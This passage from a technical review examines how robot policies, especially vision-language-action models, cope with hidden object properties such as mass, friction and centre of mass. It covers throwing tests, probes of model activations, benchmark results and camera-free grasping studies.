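Across both models, the standard cube landed in the basket 37 times out of 100, the cube with an insert that moved its centre of mass 34 times, and the light, slippery hollow cube 22 times. Compared with the standard cube, GR00T landed two fewer throws out of 50 with the insert and six fewer with the hollow cube, while ForceVLA landed one and nine fewer, respectively.

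A gap as large as the one between 37 and 22 would arise by chance only about one time in 50. The difference of three throws could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the metal insert runs from a gain of 10 percentage points to a loss of 16, so the test showed no clear drop in success from moving the centre of mass but was too small to rule out a fairly large one.

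The design also limits how well results from the cubes apply to bottles or hammers. The gripper opens to 85 mm, so the cubes must be narrower than that, and their centre of mass can't move far. If it shifted 1 cm directly away from the hand's centre of rotation, the cube would fly about 3% farther when the hand turns at 4 rad/s, or 10% farther at 14 rad/s. On a one-metre throw this is 3 to 10 cm, and the cube could often still land in the basket. By comparison, the centre of mass of the half-full bottle in the earlier example was offset by 4.5 cm.

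The training data included all three cubes, so the experiment measured how well a policy handles a mixture of familiar cubes. It can't show how a policy trained only on the standard cube would perform on the other two. If the insert also made the second cube heavier, even the small losses with that cube aren't due to balance alone.

Vo and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lower success with the hollow cube: reduced friction lets it slip during the throw, and its low mass makes its path more sensitive to release speed. The first is plausible, although a lighter cube also needs less friction to stay in the grip, which partly offsets the reduction. The second doesn't follow from the flight equations, which don't include mass, and drag has only a minor effect on a small cube at these speeds. Throwing the hollow cube without the tape, and the standard cube with it, would separate the effect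 of friction from that of mass.

### Testing the "physical blindness" explanation

Vo and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to "physical blindness", meaning that the models cannot observe the properties that determine a throw. They see support for this in the cube test, where ForceVLA averaged 51.3% and GR00T, which has no force sensor, averaged 10.7%.

The size of this gap fits the explanation under one doubtful assumption, that each cube needs a different throw and a policy that can't tell the cubes apart picks one of the three throws at random. Such a policy would succeed about a third as often as one that recognises the cube. Dividing ForceVLA's results by three gives 19%, 19% and 13%, which is not far above GR00T's 16%, 12% and 4%. But for the assumption to hold, the throw that suits the standard cube would have to miss nearly every time with the second cube, and a shift of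 a centimetre or so is unlikely to cause that.

Simulation with no variation gives a better test of why the force sensor helps. Every copy of an object there has the same hidden properties, so the sensor can reveal little about a uniform object that its appearance doesn't. ForceVLA still landed 44% of the uniform objects and GR00T landed 18%, a much larger gap than expected if the sensor's main benefit were detecting hidden properties.

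The two models come from different teams and differ in design and training as well as sensors. The force readings could also help in ways that have little to do with hidden properties, such as by showing when the fingers have touched the object.

ForceVLA's advantage over GR00T almost disappeared on a humanoid robot, where it averaged 8.7% success compared with GR00T's 6%. Vo and colleagues built a smaller set of 2,400 simulated throws for this robot, all with fixed targets. With irregular objects, GR00T did slightly better, landing 4 of 50 throws compared with ForceVLA's 3. ForceVLA should have done better with these objects if force sensing were enough to make up for being unable to see that an object's weight is off-centre.

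None of these results shows that the models can detect an object's properties without sensing force. The gain from supplying the true values suggests that the models lack useful information. It is still unknown how much of ForceVLA's lead comes from its sensor. The group could find out by retraining ForceVLA with its force readings set to zero and everything else unchanged.

### Changing mass or friction alone

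Few tests vary one property at a time, and the name of a benchmark can be misleading. In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) raised failure rates above 90% on a set of long tasks with what they call physical variations. These were rotated objects, changed lighting and distracting images placed on the table, none of which altered an object's weight or friction.

*THE COLOSSEUM* (2024), a simulated benchmark, has separate settings for mass and friction. Most of the models it tested couldn't perform the tasks that used these settings even with normal objects, so the results couldn't show a drop in success. In a task where the robot drags a cube with a stick, one model succeeded in 9 of 25 attempts normally, in 6 with a changed mass and in 3 with changed friction. The benchmark's successor, *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026), dropped both settings. It tests 19 kinds of change,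 but the only object properties among them are appearance and size.

A third benchmark, *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025), compares mass with other changes more clearly. It tested VLAs on ten simulated tasks under 15 kinds of change, one of which altered only the object's mass, and scored each attempt by how many stages of the task the robot completed. Changing the mass lowered the scores of the two stronger models, but its effect was only the 11th largest of the 15. Replacing the object with an unfamiliar one had the largest effect, and moving the object to a new position had the second largest.

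Even ranking mass 11th may overstate its effect. Each score in *REALM* is an average over 25 attempts. If single attempts have a standard deviation of 0.35 on the scale from 0 to 1, two averages will typically differ by about 0.1 by chance. The weakest visual changes in the ranking had a measured effect of about 0.12, only slightly more than this chance difference.

These tasks mostly involve slow movements, which may explain why mass mattered so little. Xu also isolated mass, by testing whether six VLAs moved differently with heavier versions of the same objects than with the originals.

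Larger changes in mass can reduce success further. *PiHand* (Berndt, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated hands that move objects along a set path, and varied the objects' mass from half to four times its normal value. As the mass rose, success fell from 58.5% to 27.6% for one existing method and from 62.8% to 20.6% for another. The paper's own method, which first learns from recordings of people handling objects, fell only from 72.4% to 64.0%. The drop therefore ranged from 8 to 42 points, depending on how the policy had learned.

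In these tests the policies received the object's exact position and speed at every step, so they could respond when a heavy object began to sag. A policy that works from camera images has less precise information and may do worse.

*Embracing Bulky Objects with Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes a simulated humanoid robot that learned to carry a cylinder by wrapping its arms around it. The robot succeeded in every trial with 3 kg objects. With 7 kg objects, it failed in two of 30 trials with cylinders (93% success), four of 30 with spheres (87%) and six of 30 with boxes (80%).

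In *HLO-AMP* (2026), another humanoid carried boxes. Tripling the range of masses, to an average load of 10.3 kg, cut its success to half the normal rate. The paper attributes this mainly to the limited strength of the robot's motors. A robot that isn't strong enough to carry a box will fail even if it knows the exact weight, so a drop in success under heavier loads doesn't by itself show that a hidden property caused the failure.

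The same humanoid kept 98% of its normal success under pushes three times as strong as those in training, partly because it could pick up a dropped box and carry on. A robot that throws an object cannot recover this way. Making the boxes 30% larger or smaller reduced the humanoid's success to between 65% and 75% of normal, even though a box's size is visible to a camera.

### Changing the centre of mass alone

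No benchmark described here reports results for changing only an object's centre of mass. *Learning to Throw-Flip* comes closest for throwing, using a bar with a movable weight, but the experimenters measured how many practice rounds the robot needed after the weight was moved, not how far its success rate had fallen.

Hiding an extra weight inside an object is easier than moving one already there, but it changes the object's mass as well as its balance. In *ArtReg* (2025), experimenters put a 500-gram metal cylinder into objects that weighed 200 to 400 grams, more than doubling their mass. The objects looked the same but turned when the robot pushed them through their geometric centre. The turning can be attributed to the shifted centre of mass, because extra weight spread evenly would not have caused it. A lower success rate would have been harder to interpret, because either change could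 have caused it.

Researchers studying grasping have usually kept the object the same and changed where the robot grips it. In the clearest case, Huang and colleagues' robot went from 20% to 100% success with a hammer when it gripped near the balance point. The X-ray experiment in *XDen-1K* suggests that small errors in locating the centre of mass matter. Grasps guided by an image-based method succeeded less often than those guided by X-ray reconstructions. In Zhang and colleagues' density-estimation tests, the image-based method misplaced the centre of mass by about 5 mm on average, which may help explain the difference. The grasping and density tests may not have used the same objects, but 5 mm is close to the 7 mm offset at which an object held between 1 cm pads starts to turn before it slides.

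*AnyGrasp* (2022), the paper describing the planner that proposed those grasps, had earlier found a smaller effect from favouring grips near the centre of mass. A robot lifted one long, heavy object 25 times with this preference and 25 times without it. The object slipped in the fingers 11 times with the preference and 16 times without, a difference that could easily be chance.

Only 3 of the 16 slips ended in a failed grasp. In the other 13, the object moved in the fingers but the robot still lifted it. A robot that then threw the object would start its swing with the weight in a different place than at the initial grasp.

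## Why policies repeat the same motion for a heavier object

An imitation policy learns to lift heavy objects differently from light ones only if its demonstrations include this difference and its inputs indicate which objects are heavy. Much of the data used to train vision-language-action models (VLAs) meets neither condition.

### How training produces one lift for every weight

Suppose a policy sets the upward speed of the hand from an object's visible size s and its mass m:

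speed = c + u·s + w·m.

Imitation training fits c, u and w to the recorded speeds. If the people steering the robot lifted everything at about the same speed, u and w come out close to zero, and the policy's lift speed barely changes with mass. They have little reason to vary the lift, since one motion often works for many objects and the recordings mostly show successful lifts.

Simulated training data can also misrepresent how heavy objects are. LIBERO is a simulated benchmark of 40 tabletop tasks that researchers often use to train and test VLAs. Xu points out that every object in it has the same density, 100 kg/m³, a tenth that of water. The physics engine calculates an object's mass by multiplying this density by the volume of the shape it uses to detect contact. A metal coffee pot therefore weighs the same as a cardboard carton of equal volume.

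Because density is uniform, mass gives the policy almost no information beyond size. Even if the demonstrators had lifted heavier objects more slowly, the policy couldn't have learned from the data whether speed should depend on size (s) or mass (m). A policy that used size would do as well in LIBERO as one that used mass, but it would treat a full bottle and a half-full one alike. Uniform density also means that no object is bottom-heavy unless its shape makes it so.

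A newer benchmark, *Toward Visually Realistic Simulation* (2026), uses an AI model to estimate each object's density from a rendered image, so a steel pan can be heavier than a plastic one. But because the density depends on the object's appearance, the benchmark doesn't teach a policy that two identical-looking cartons can differ in weight.

### Reading mass from a model's activations

Xu examined whether seven VLAs represent physical properties. As a neural network processes an image and an instruction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe estimates a property from these numbers by multiplying each one by a fixed weight and adding the results. Training changes the probe's weights but not the network. If the probe is accurate on objects left out of its training, the activations contain the property in a form that is easy to read.

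The test used 200 objects from one collection of real-robot recordings and 88 from another. GPT-4.1, a language model, labelled each object with 12 properties. The five physical properties were mass, fragility, deformability, friction and size. The others included category, material, price and whether the object is known for making a sound. For properties with a natural order, such as mass, the probe predicted which of two objects ranked higher, so guessing would be right half the time.

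Probes predicted all 12 properties better than chance. The table shows their margin over chance when they used the activations for the object's name in the instruction.

| Property | Accuracy above guessing |
|---|---|
| Category | 41 points |
| Material | 37 points |
| Sound | 31 points |
| Price | 30 points |
| Mass | 19 points |
| Fragility | 19 points |

Fragility ranked 10th of the 12 properties and mass 11th. The comparison with category and material isn't quite fair, because a perfect probe could beat guessing by only 50 percentage points on mass but by 90 on a property with ten possible labels. But sound and price use the same scale as mass, and the probes ordered pairs correctly about 80% of the time for those two, compared with 69% for mass.

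Noisier labels may explain part of that gap. For sound, GPT-4.1 agreed with human reference data on 96% of comparisons, but for mass it agreed with measured weights on only about 84%. Label noise can't explain the result for size, which was harder to read than category, material, sound or price in nearly every part of the models, even though agreement was 97%.

GPT-4.1 labelled objects based on their names, so the probe tested general knowledge, such as whether a kettle usually weighs more than a sponge. A model could score perfectly and still have no information about whether a particular bottle is full.

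Xu also used representational similarity analysis, which checks whether objects that are alike in some property also have similar activations. It measures the distance between the activations for every pair of objects and correlates those distances with the differences in the property. A score of 1 means both measures rank the pairs identically, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. In the activations for the object's name, usual location scored 0.29 and material 0.28, while no physical property scored above 0.21. Fragility scored zero or less in the activations for images and actions, even though a probe could decode it from them.

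Each VLA starts as a vision-language model trained on images and text. Robot training made mass 8 points harder and fragility 10 points harder to read from the object's name. But it made mass 8 points easier to read from the image, so robot training doesn't simply erase information about weight.

### Making familiar containers heavier

A policy can represent an object's mass without using it to choose a motion. To test this, Xu ran LIBERO-trained versions of six of the models on 23 tasks, with 20 attempts per setup. Realistic contents made the containers 8 to 25 times heavier, up to 648 grams, without changing their shape or starting position. The simulator treated the contents as extra mass, so they didn't slosh.

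Thirteen tasks used sealed containers, such as cartons and a wine bottle. Filling them didn't change the image, so only the instruction could signal the extra weight.

| Setup | Object named in the instruction | Mass of the carton |
|---|---|---|
| Original | milk | 31.7 g |
| Rephrase | carton of milk | 31.7 g |
| Empty | empty carton of milk | 31.7 g |
| Full | full carton of milk | 308.9 g |

The other ten tasks used mugs and a bowl. Here the instruction stayed the same, and the camera could see the coffee or soup.

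People lift heavier objects later and more slowly. To see whether the models also adjusted, Xu compared the ten commands that each policy issued from the moment the fingers began to close. The difference d between two attempts is the root mean square of the differences between their commands. The comparison between setups is then

R = (average d between original and changed attempts) / (average d between attempts in the same setup).

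The denominator is needed because a policy's commands vary somewhat even between attempts with the same carton. If R is about 1, switching to the full carton changes the commands no more than repeating the attempt with the original carton does, so the policy has made no detectable adjustment.

A small adjustment could still go unnoticed. If the average commands shift by Δ and commands in both setups have a run-to-run standard deviation of σ, then roughly

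R ≈ √(1 + Δ²/2σ²).

An R of 1.05 would correspond to a shift of nearly 0.5 standard deviations, and an R of 1.40 to about 1.4 standard deviations. The table gives R for the vertical part of the commands, where an adjustment to weight should show most clearly.

| Model | Rephrase | Empty | Full, sealed | Full, visible contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| π0.5 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
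| π0-FAST | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.33 |
| SmolVLA | 1.40 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 0.98 |
| VLA-JEPA | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| OpenVLA | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.03 |

SmolVLA is the clearest exception, but it was evidently responding to the wording of the instruction rather than to the weight. It commanded a slower lift whenever the wording changed. The lift slowed by 9.3 mm per step when the instruction called the container empty and by 9.2 mm per step when the instruction called it full.

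π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA commanded faster lifts in all ten tasks when the contents were visible. Xu counts this against them because people do the opposite. The sight of the contents is a more likely cause than their weight, because both models barely changed their commands for the sealed containers, which had also become much heavier. If the models were responding to weight, faster commands could be a sensible way to compensate for an arm that lags under a load. Showing coffee in the mug without adding its mass would test whether the sight alone causes the faster commands.

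R also provides little information about later adjustments. For the three models that plan 50 steps at a time, Xu kept only attempts in which all ten commands came from the chunk that included the grasp. This isolates the response to the words or image but excludes any correction made in the next chunk, after the arm has taken the load.

### How much of the lost success was due to weight

Success with the full sealed containers fell from 71% to 12% for SmolVLA and from 81% to 49% for OpenVLA. But rewording the instruction at the original mass lowered success nearly as much. The full setup lowered success by at most 8 percentage points for any model compared with the empty setup. With 260 attempts per setup, two success rates near 50% would typically differ by about 4 points by chance, so even an 8-point drop is weak evidence that the weight mattered.

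Other tests confirm that rewording an instruction can by itself greatly lower a policy's success rate. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording lowered π0.5's success from 99.2% to 70.6% on LIBERO-Goal, one of the LIBERO benchmark's four groups of tasks, but caused no loss on LIBERO-Long. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), OpenVLA succeeded in 23.0% of tasks with reworded instructions, while a later variant, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 79.5%. On real robots, *ATOM-Bench* (2026) measured a smaller drop from rewording, from 78.3% to 71.7%, and changing the background lowered success only to 76.7%.

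When the contents were visible, success fell from 93% to 74% for π0-FAST and from 90% to 77% for π0.5. The wording can't explain these losses, but the image and the weight changed together, so their effects can't be separated. In one attempt, π0.5 dropped a mug whose mass had risen from 16.5 to 186.1 grams.

A policy can also handle an object poorly and still succeed. Higham and colleagues show a successful attempt in which the robot dropped a bowl and picked it up again. When they moved the camera, π0.5 and another model, VLANeXt, succeeded at similar rates (69.7% and 68.0%), but π0.5's successful attempts took 22.5% longer than normal, compared with 4.2% for VLANeXt. A policy might therefore handle a full carton less well without failing more often.

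### Heavier loads in the same simulator

Xu's sealed-container test never combined the original instruction with a heavier object. In *RoboAda*, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test in which they made LIBERO's objects heavier without changing their appearance. These objects normally weigh 5 to 136 grams, with a median of 23 grams. Success did not change in a pilot that made them 20 times heavier and cut their friction to a tenth. This suggests that the visible contents, rather than their weight, may have caused much of the drop with Xu's mugs and bowls. But the pilot tested only one policy, and the paper doesn't report the success rates.

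At 100 times the normal mass, when the median object weighs 2.3 kg, one policy's success rate fell from 98.8% to 58.0%. Five policies averaged 59.0%, with large differences between groups of tasks.

| LIBERO task group | Average success at 100 times the mass |
|---|---|
| Spatial | 87.8% |
| Goal | 74.6% |
| Object | 49.2% |
| Long | 24.4% |

The arm's response probably explains more of these failures than the grip does. By the earlier formula for a balanced object, the pilot required 200 times the original squeeze, while the heavier objects with normal friction required only 100 times. If the simulator applied the pilot's lower friction at the fingers, slipping can't explain why only the heavier objects caused failures. But those objects put five times as much load on the arm as the pilot did.

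*Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) explains why an unknown object makes a robot's hand sag. The controller cancels gravity using estimates of the arm's own mass, so the object's weight leaves an uncorrected torque at each joint. The hand drops until the controller pushes back hard enough to support the object. If the controller acts like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the 277 grams of milk in Xu's full carton would lower the hand by 2.7 mm, and a 2.3 kg object by 23 mm.

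Another result from *RoboAda* supports this explanation. When Zhang and colleagues corrected the commands to the arm but not the gripper, average success on LIBERO-Object rose from 49.2% to 83.8%. The arm was strong enough to lift most of these objects, and the planned path usually worked once the hand followed it.

A typical arm also has far more inertia than the objects it handles. In *When Robots Outweigh Objects*, Park, Bronars and Agrawal (2026) found that the arms in public simulated demonstrations had an average effective mass of 6 to 16 kg at the point of contact, while the objects weighed 8 to 250 grams. Effective mass is the force needed per unit of acceleration at that point. Adding 277 grams to 6 kg raises the effective mass by less than 5%, which a slow lift can tolerate more easily than a throw.

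In simulated pushing tasks, Park and colleagues found that imitation policies usually succeeded more often with heavier objects, because a small error in a command moved the object less. But they trained a separate policy for each combination of robot and object mass, so none of these policies encountered an unexpected weight.

Faults in LIBERO make some of its results less certain. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) reports that the stored starting positions in LIBERO-Object place objects partly inside the floor, so the simulator ejects them at up to 1.38 m/s before the policy acts. Some LIBERO-Long tasks have a similar fault. Heavier objects caused the most failures in these two groups of tasks, and ten of Xu's 13 sealed-container tasks came from LIBERO-Object. If mass affects where the ejected objects land, some attempts with heavier objects began with the objects in different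 places. Correcting the arm's commands wouldn't fix that, so the recovery in *RoboAda* suggests that the changed positions aren't the main cause of the failures.

### Weak encoding and failure to use it

Xu's results suggest that the models encode physical properties weakly and don't reliably use what they encode to adjust their motion. The study doesn't show how much each of these faults contributes to the unchanged lifts. The probes tested the models before LIBERO training, on images from real robots, while the lifting test used versions trained on LIBERO. With only 13 LIBERO objects, probes of those versions would have been too unreliable.

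A probe for mass identifies a direction in which a policy's activations shift as objects get heavier. A stronger test would be to shift the activations along that direction, keep the image and instruction the same, and check whether the lift changes. If the probe worked well but the lift stayed the same, the fault would be in how the policy uses the information.

Fixing weak encoding requires training inputs that carry the object's actual weight, such as a written label or the load on the arm. It also requires a training objective that encourages the model to retain that information, such as predicting mass while it learns to move.

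A policy that fails to use mass needs training examples in which the right motion depends on weight. In the speed formula, m has to vary while s stays fixed, and the recorded speeds have to vary with m. The same carton could appear at several weights, with demonstrations that handle each one differently or a reward that penalises tilting and dropping. The wording and appearance should vary independently of the weight, so that the policy can't rely on them instead.

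Lee and colleagues use the robot's own errors to train the policy. Their method measures how far the executed motion deviates from the commanded one, subtracts that deviation from the command, and trains the policy toward the corrected command. If a heavy object makes the hand rise too little, the policy can learn to command a larger movement without a separate estimate of the object's mass.

Even information stated in the instruction may not affect what a policy does. In a simulated laboratory task in *Labference* (2026), two vision-language-action models (VLAs) had to choose a weight that matched a required mass. They chose correctly in only 20% and 18% of attempts, and in some runs they kept picking the same weight even when the required mass changed. They could often grasp and move the weight, so the main problem was choosing the right one. The models may have encoded the number poorly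 or failed to connect it to their choice.

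## What a robot without cameras can and cannot detect

Researchers have built robots that grasp without cameras for use in darkness, dust or smoke, or where something blocks the view. They use "blind" and "vision-free" for very different systems. Without a camera, a robot can't see an object's position and shape, but it loses no information about the weight of a closed opaque bottle, which a camera image doesn't show. What the robot can still detect depends on its remaining sensors and on whether it has touched the object yet.

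### Three kinds of vision-free control

The simplest robot without cameras replays a fixed motion. Its joint controllers use position readings to stay on the planned path, but nothing about the object can change that path.

A robot that relies on proprioception can change its movement when a joint stops early or sags under a load. Tactile and force sensors add measurements from the wrist or from the hand's contact with the object.

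| Control | Position | Weight | Centre of mass | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed motion | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Proprioception | After contact, from where the joints stop | During the lift, from the load on the arm | During the lift, by comparing the load on several joints | Late, when a finger closes further or the load drops |
| Touch or force | At contact, from which sensor responds | During the lift, if a sensor measures the downward pull | During the lift, if a sensor measures the turning moment | As it starts, if a sensor measures sideways force or movement |

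*See to Reach, Feel to Grasp* (Alexiev, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and proprioceptive finger control in simulation. An arm brought a five-fingered hand to each of 78 household objects. When the fingers closed at a fixed rate and the arm lifted on a timer, the robot grasped 31% of the objects. A learned policy that received only the finger joints' positions and commands grasped 96%.

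The arm received the object's position in both cases, so the experiment tested whether the fingers could grasp an object without cameras, not whether the robot could find one. The learned policy also controlled when the arm lifted, and it could retry failed grasps within a 30-second limit. On a larger set of objects, it succeeded in 85% of single attempts and, with retries, grasped 95% of the objects within the time limit.

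The real hand picked up 29 different objects, but Alexiev and colleagues ran no repeated trials, so there is no real-world figure to compare with the 96% success rate in simulation.

### How joint readings reveal contact

A finger's motor typically acts like a spring that pulls the joint toward its commanded angle. If the finger is still, and ignoring friction, the motor's torque is

τ = K × (commanded angle − measured angle),

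where K is the stiffness of the controller. Suppose K is 2 newton-metres per radian, and an object stops the finger 0.3 radians short of its command. The torque is 0.6 newton-metres, which presses a fingertip 8 cm from the joint against the object with 7.5 newtons. The robot can calculate this force without a force sensor.

The same gap between command and measurement can also appear when the finger has hit the table or another finger, when its joint is sticking, or when it is still moving. Alexiev and colleagues encountered the last of these problems. Their policy worked best when the gap it received was measured from the speed-limited command that the motors were following. Success fell from 96% to 60% when they instead measured the gap from the policy's final target, which a moving finger may not have had time to reach.

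A short history of readings helps to separate these causes, because contact produces a gap that persists. In *Blind Dexterity* (Bhatt, Kaidanov and colleagues, 2026), a simulated humanoid had to find a football with its foot and trap it, using joint readings and an orientation sensor. The ball could lie anywhere in a 30 by 40 cm area, and the robot swept its foot across the area until it touched the ball. A separate network could estimate the ball's position well from the joint readings only after that contact.

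The robot trapped the ball in 92.9% of attempts when a network estimated the ball's position, compared with 99.8% when the policy received the true position. Bhatt and colleagues trained both policies the same way, so the difference is a fairly clean measure of the effect of missing position data. But the network had trained on that ball, and the test didn't include estimating an unfamiliar object's weight or balance.

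*Learning to infer and manipulate through distributed whole-arm interaction* (2026) describes a soft arm that locates an object, wraps around it and grasps it using only proprioception from sensors embedded in the arm.

### Searching before the first touch

A robot without cameras cannot measure an object's position until it touches the object. In *No Need to Look!*, Bartunek, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026) covered most of an industrial arm with pressure-sensitive skin so that the whole arm could search a table. The arm lowered itself repeatedly, moving sideways between attempts, until one of its ten skin pads touched something.

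Even the smallest pad narrowed the search only to a 12 cm square. The robot then probed that square with its gripper from two directions at right angles, using a force sensor at the wrist. It took the point where the two lines of approach crossed as the object's centre.

The robot took 197 seconds on average to find and remove one object, compared with 1,198 seconds when it searched with the gripper alone. It succeeded in 85.7% of 210 real attempts with five objects.

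The crossing point, which Bartunek and colleagues call an estimate of the centre of mass, is only a rough estimate of the middle of the object's outline because it is based on two contacts. The centre of mass may be elsewhere. The robot also can't determine the object's orientation from these contacts, so the gripper often met rectangular objects at a poor angle.

The robot could find an object only if it was heavy enough for the force sensor to detect, so the experimenters filled the hollow objects with small stones. An object on a table resists a slow push with a force of at most μmg, the friction coefficient times its weight, before it slides. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, that is 3.1 newtons for the full 0.63 kg bottle in the earlier example, but only 0.15 newtons for the empty 30-gram shell. A robot without cameras might find the full bottle but push the empty one away without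 registering a contact.

*GLoTouch* (2026) describes a robot that searches a dark container for a particular object, using proprioception, a wrist force sensor and touch-sensitive fingertips. The robot starts with a 3D model of the target and the number of objects in the container, but not their positions. Each contact may move or turn an object, so earlier measurements can become wrong.

### Missed grasps, tilted grasps and ambiguous loads

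Like TossingBot, Bartunek and colleagues' robot detected a missed grasp from the gap between its fingers, and then tried again. But on the real table, a failed grasp usually knocked the object over, and the robot could no longer pick it up.

A tilted grasp is harder to detect. If a round bottle turns about the line between two fingers, the gap between the fingers doesn't change. Readings from sensors that only register contact may not change either, because the bottle still touches both pads. The robot could detect the turn from a change in the load on its wrist, or from a sensor that measures how the object moves across the pad.

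The load on the arm can also be ambiguous. Suppose the arm is holding the half-full bottle level, with its 300 ml of water frozen in the base and the base pointing away from the arm. The bottle's centre of mass is then 4.5 cm beyond the fingers, which adds 0.33 × 9.81 × 0.045 = 0.15 newton-metres of torque at a shoulder joint 70 cm behind the fingers. A balanced bottle 21 grams heavier would produce the same torque at that joint.

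The torque at a wrist joint 10 cm behind the fingers can distinguish the two explanations, because the offset still adds 0.15 newton-metres there, while an extra 21 grams adds only 0.02. The robot therefore has to compare torques at two or more joints, and errors from friction in those joints have to be smaller than these differences.

An upright bottle held by its middle exerts no turning moment, so even with perfect sensor readings the robot can't tell how far the centre of mass is below its fingers. It has to tilt or accelerate the bottle to find out, and either movement can also shift any liquid inside.

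### Two blind-grasping studies

Two studies from 2026 had very different success rates on real robots. *Blind Dexterous Grasping via Real2Sim2Real Tactile Policy Learning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 27 successes in 100 attempts. *Why Look at It at All?* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports 177 successes in 180 attempts (98.3%), with ten attempts per object. Both studies trained their policies in simulation and counted an attempt as successful only if the robot held the lifted object for about a second.

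| | Luo and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hand | Four fingers, 16 joints, on a moving arm | Three fingers, 9 joints, on a fixed frame |
| Sensing, besides joint positions | 44 on/off contact channels | Force along one axis at each fingertip |
| Real objects | 20, mostly rigid and 3D-printed | 6 printed shapes and 12 everyday items |
| Start of a real attempt | Object placed at random in a 4 × 4 cm area | Same starting conditions each time |
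| Object position in training | Varied by up to 5 cm | Varied by up to 3 cm |
| Mass in training | 0.8 to 1.2 times normal | Varied; the printed range appears to contain an error |
| Centre of mass in training | Shifted by up to 5 mm | No variation listed |

Luo and colleagues gave their robot a harder task than Lee and colleagues did, because the policy had to move the arm as well as the fingers. Of its 73 failures, 23 were emergency stops, typically after the arm or hand had moved into an unsafe position, and 15 were empty grasps. Lee and colleagues' gripper was on a fixed frame, so it couldn't move into an unsafe arm position, and it had less searching to do because the object always started in the same place. They acknowledge that their policy is sensitive to the object's starting position and can't move the gripper to centre the object.

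In the other 35 failures, the object slipped during the lift, which arm movement doesn't explain. Excluding emergency stops and empty grasps, the hand held on in 27 of 62 attempts, or 44%. A ball and a cylinder slipped in all five of their attempts, while the three-fingered gripper held a printed sphere and two printed cylinders every time.

The fingertips probably account for some of this difference. Lee and colleagues used elastic fingertips, which increase friction and spread under pressure. The four-fingered hand also had soft fingertips, but objects often touched parts of the hand that had no sensor. Luo and colleagues suggest that their rigid, printed objects made slipping worse, but that can't be the whole explanation because the gripper with elastic fingertips also lifted printed shapes.

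The training method made a large difference on both robots. Lee and colleagues first trained a teacher policy that received the object's true position and motion, then trained a second policy to imitate the teacher's successful grasps using only joint positions and fingertip forces. When they trained a policy by reinforcement learning with only those readings from the start, the same gripper succeeded with the same objects only 37.2% of the time.

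Luo and colleagues first trained part of the four-fingered hand's network to reconstruct the object's shape and position from touch. Without this step, the real hand succeeded in 6 of 100 attempts, down from 27. Even with it, the policy succeeded in only 51.8% of simulated attempts, so it was already weak before it was used on the real hand.

They also adjusted the simulator so that its contacts happened at nearly the same time as the real ones, which cut the average timing error from 426 to 96 milliseconds. It isn't clear whether this improved real grasps, because the paper reports 27 successes both with and without the adjustment.

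When Luo and colleagues replaced the three-fingered gripper's on/off signals with contact strengths in simulation, success barely changed (59.2% compared with 60.4%). Measuring force may still help, because a simulator that reproduces slip poorly could hide the benefit.

The gripper failed three times, all with a mustard bottle, which it lifted in 7 of 10 attempts. The bottle was 21 cm tall, and the tallest training object was 10 cm. Lee and colleagues think the bottle's height was the likely cause. A tall bottle's centre of mass can also be further from the fingers than a shorter object's can, but they didn't measure the position of the bottle's centre of mass.

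Another policy, which learned from human demonstrations on the real objects, lifted the mustard bottle in all ten attempts. The human operators could see the bottle, but the recordings contained only joint positions and fingertip forces. Its success suggests that the gripper's sensors were good enough for the task and that the first policy lacked suitable training. The evidence is weak, because chance would produce a difference of 7 versus 10 successes about one time in five.

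Neither group tested the same real shape with different weights or centres of mass, and neither tested throwing. Luo and colleagues varied weight and centre of mass in training, but their 5 mm shift in the centre of mass is a ninth of the 4.5 cm offset in the half-full bottle. We therefore can't predict from the 98.3% success rate at lifting how the gripper would handle identical bottles with different contents, especially when it swings them.

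### Why touch may come too late in a throw

In the earlier example, the arm took 0.3 seconds to reach throwing speed. An off-centre load that the robot could not detect while the bottle was upright can start to twist the grip during this swing, but the robot has very little time to respond.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Swing in the earlier example | 300 ms |
| Gripper-opening delay estimated by Turcato and colleagues | About 260 ms |
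| One step of Alexiev and colleagues' hand policy | 84 ms |
| One step of Lee and colleagues' policy | 50 ms |
| One frame from a camera running at 30 frames per second | 33 ms |

A policy that runs every 50 milliseconds can issue about six commands during the swing, and one that runs every 84 milliseconds can issue three or four. Some throws are faster. Mahboob and Weng give 50 milliseconds for the phase in which a skilled person's arm accelerates an American football.

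The gripper's delay may take up most of the remaining time. Turcato and colleagues explain that most grippers run outside the robot's real-time control loop, so they open some time after the command. With a delay of 260 milliseconds, the robot would have to send the command 40 milliseconds after the swing began. It could still use later readings to adjust the arm's speed, but not the moment of release.

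A robot that first detects the bottle pivoting as the fingers open may have no command left to send.

Cameras often don't help during a throw either. In *Catch, Throw, Repeat*, Lippert, Ploeger and colleagues (2026) observe that most earlier work on robotic throwing stops using vision once the release motion begins. Their robot juggles balls with a human partner. As a ball approaches, the robot uses camera tracking to update its planned movement up to 20 times a second. After the catch, it carries and throws the ball in an open-loop motion.

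The joint controllers still run 500 times a second during that throw, but they correct only the arm's deviation from its plan. They wouldn't change the release speed if the ball pivoted or sat differently in the hand.

Lippert and colleagues stop replanning to make the release more consistent. This works better for identical balls resting in a funnel-shaped hand than it would for bottles whose contents vary.

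### What cameras add, and what they miss

A camera can show an object's location, shape and orientation before the robot touches it. If a bottle is clear, the camera may also show the liquid level. The 600 ml bottle in the earlier example holds 30 ml per centimetre of height, so misreading the water level by 1 cm changes the estimated mass by 30 grams. The robot can also estimate the centre of mass from the level while the bottle is still.

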